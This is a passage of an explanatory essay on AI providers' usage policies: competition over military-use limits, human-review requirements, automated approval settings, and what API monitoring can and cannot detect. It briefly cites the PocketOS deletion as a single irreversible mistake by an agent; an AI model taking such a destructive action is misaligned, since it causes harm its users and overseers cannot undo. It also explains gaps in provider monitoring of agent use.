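Customers sometimes use competition between AI companies to put pressure on a particular rule. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics thought its agreement still allowed a broad range of military uses. Anthropic would have lost less by refusing if the department had had no other supplier.

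But the refusal also attracted customers. In the following days, Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts. Setting a limit can therefore help or hurt a provider in the competition for customers, depending on which customers it wants.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all ended up with some version of a requirement for human review, so this competition is probably not steadily weakening usage policies. If it were, one provider would probably have dropped the requirement to win over banks and insurers, and the others would have followed. Perhaps their customers want the requirement, or already have to review such decisions by law. It may also be little burden on customers because nobody can easily check whether they follow it. In their product settings, however, Anthropic and Cursor both now offer an automated check in place of most approval prompts. If competition for customers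 is increasing autonomy, it is probably doing so more through these settings than through written policies.

### What a provider can see

A provider receives whatever the harness sends to its model, including instructions, tool descriptions and the results of earlier actions. This is often enough to recognise spam or an attempted break-in. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reported in 2025 that since February 2024 OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks that violated its policies. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* page describes a similar mix of automated systems and human review.

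A missing reviewer is much harder to detect. Suppose an insurer's agent declines to renew 400 policies a day. Each time, the model outputs a request to decline the renewal, and the harness later returns a confirmation. The provider may see the same text whether an experienced underwriter studied the case, someone clicked "approve" without reading it, or the software approved it automatically. A pause before the confirmation might mean that a person was thinking or that the database was slow. Even if one person reviews every case, an eight-hour day allows only 72 seconds per case.

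In its own study of API traffic, Anthropic could give only upper bounds for human involvement. Its policy now requires meaningful review by a qualified person, which is even harder to recognise from the traffic.

Providers may not know who is using an agent. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends that developers attach an identifier for each user but doesn't require it. Without identifiers, it is hard to pick out one careless user among thousands.

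Customers' wishes have also limited the data providers can examine later. When OpenAI announced in March 2023 that monitoring had replaced advance review, it also introduced a default 30-day limit on keeping API data, with stricter options for customers who needed them. Businesses have good reasons to want their data deleted, but OpenAI made both changes in response to the same round of customer feedback, and so came to rely more on monitoring while having less data to investigate.

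Monitoring works best against repeated misuse, because a provider can cut off a spammer after the first thousand messages. It does little about a single irreversible mistake such as the PocketOS deletion, where suspending the account would not have restored the data. Suspension also deters developers less if they can easily switch to another provider. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, has criticised providers for imposing far fewer safety requirements on products that others build through their APIs than on their own products.

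A usage rule may influence careful customers even if nobody can enforce it. Anthropic makes users responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems, which gives a bank's lawyers a reason to insist on human review. In the forum thread about OpenAI's registration rules, developers discussed a possible ban on storing users' API keys. One asked how OpenAI would know, while another advised checking with OpenAI first to avoid losing the account.
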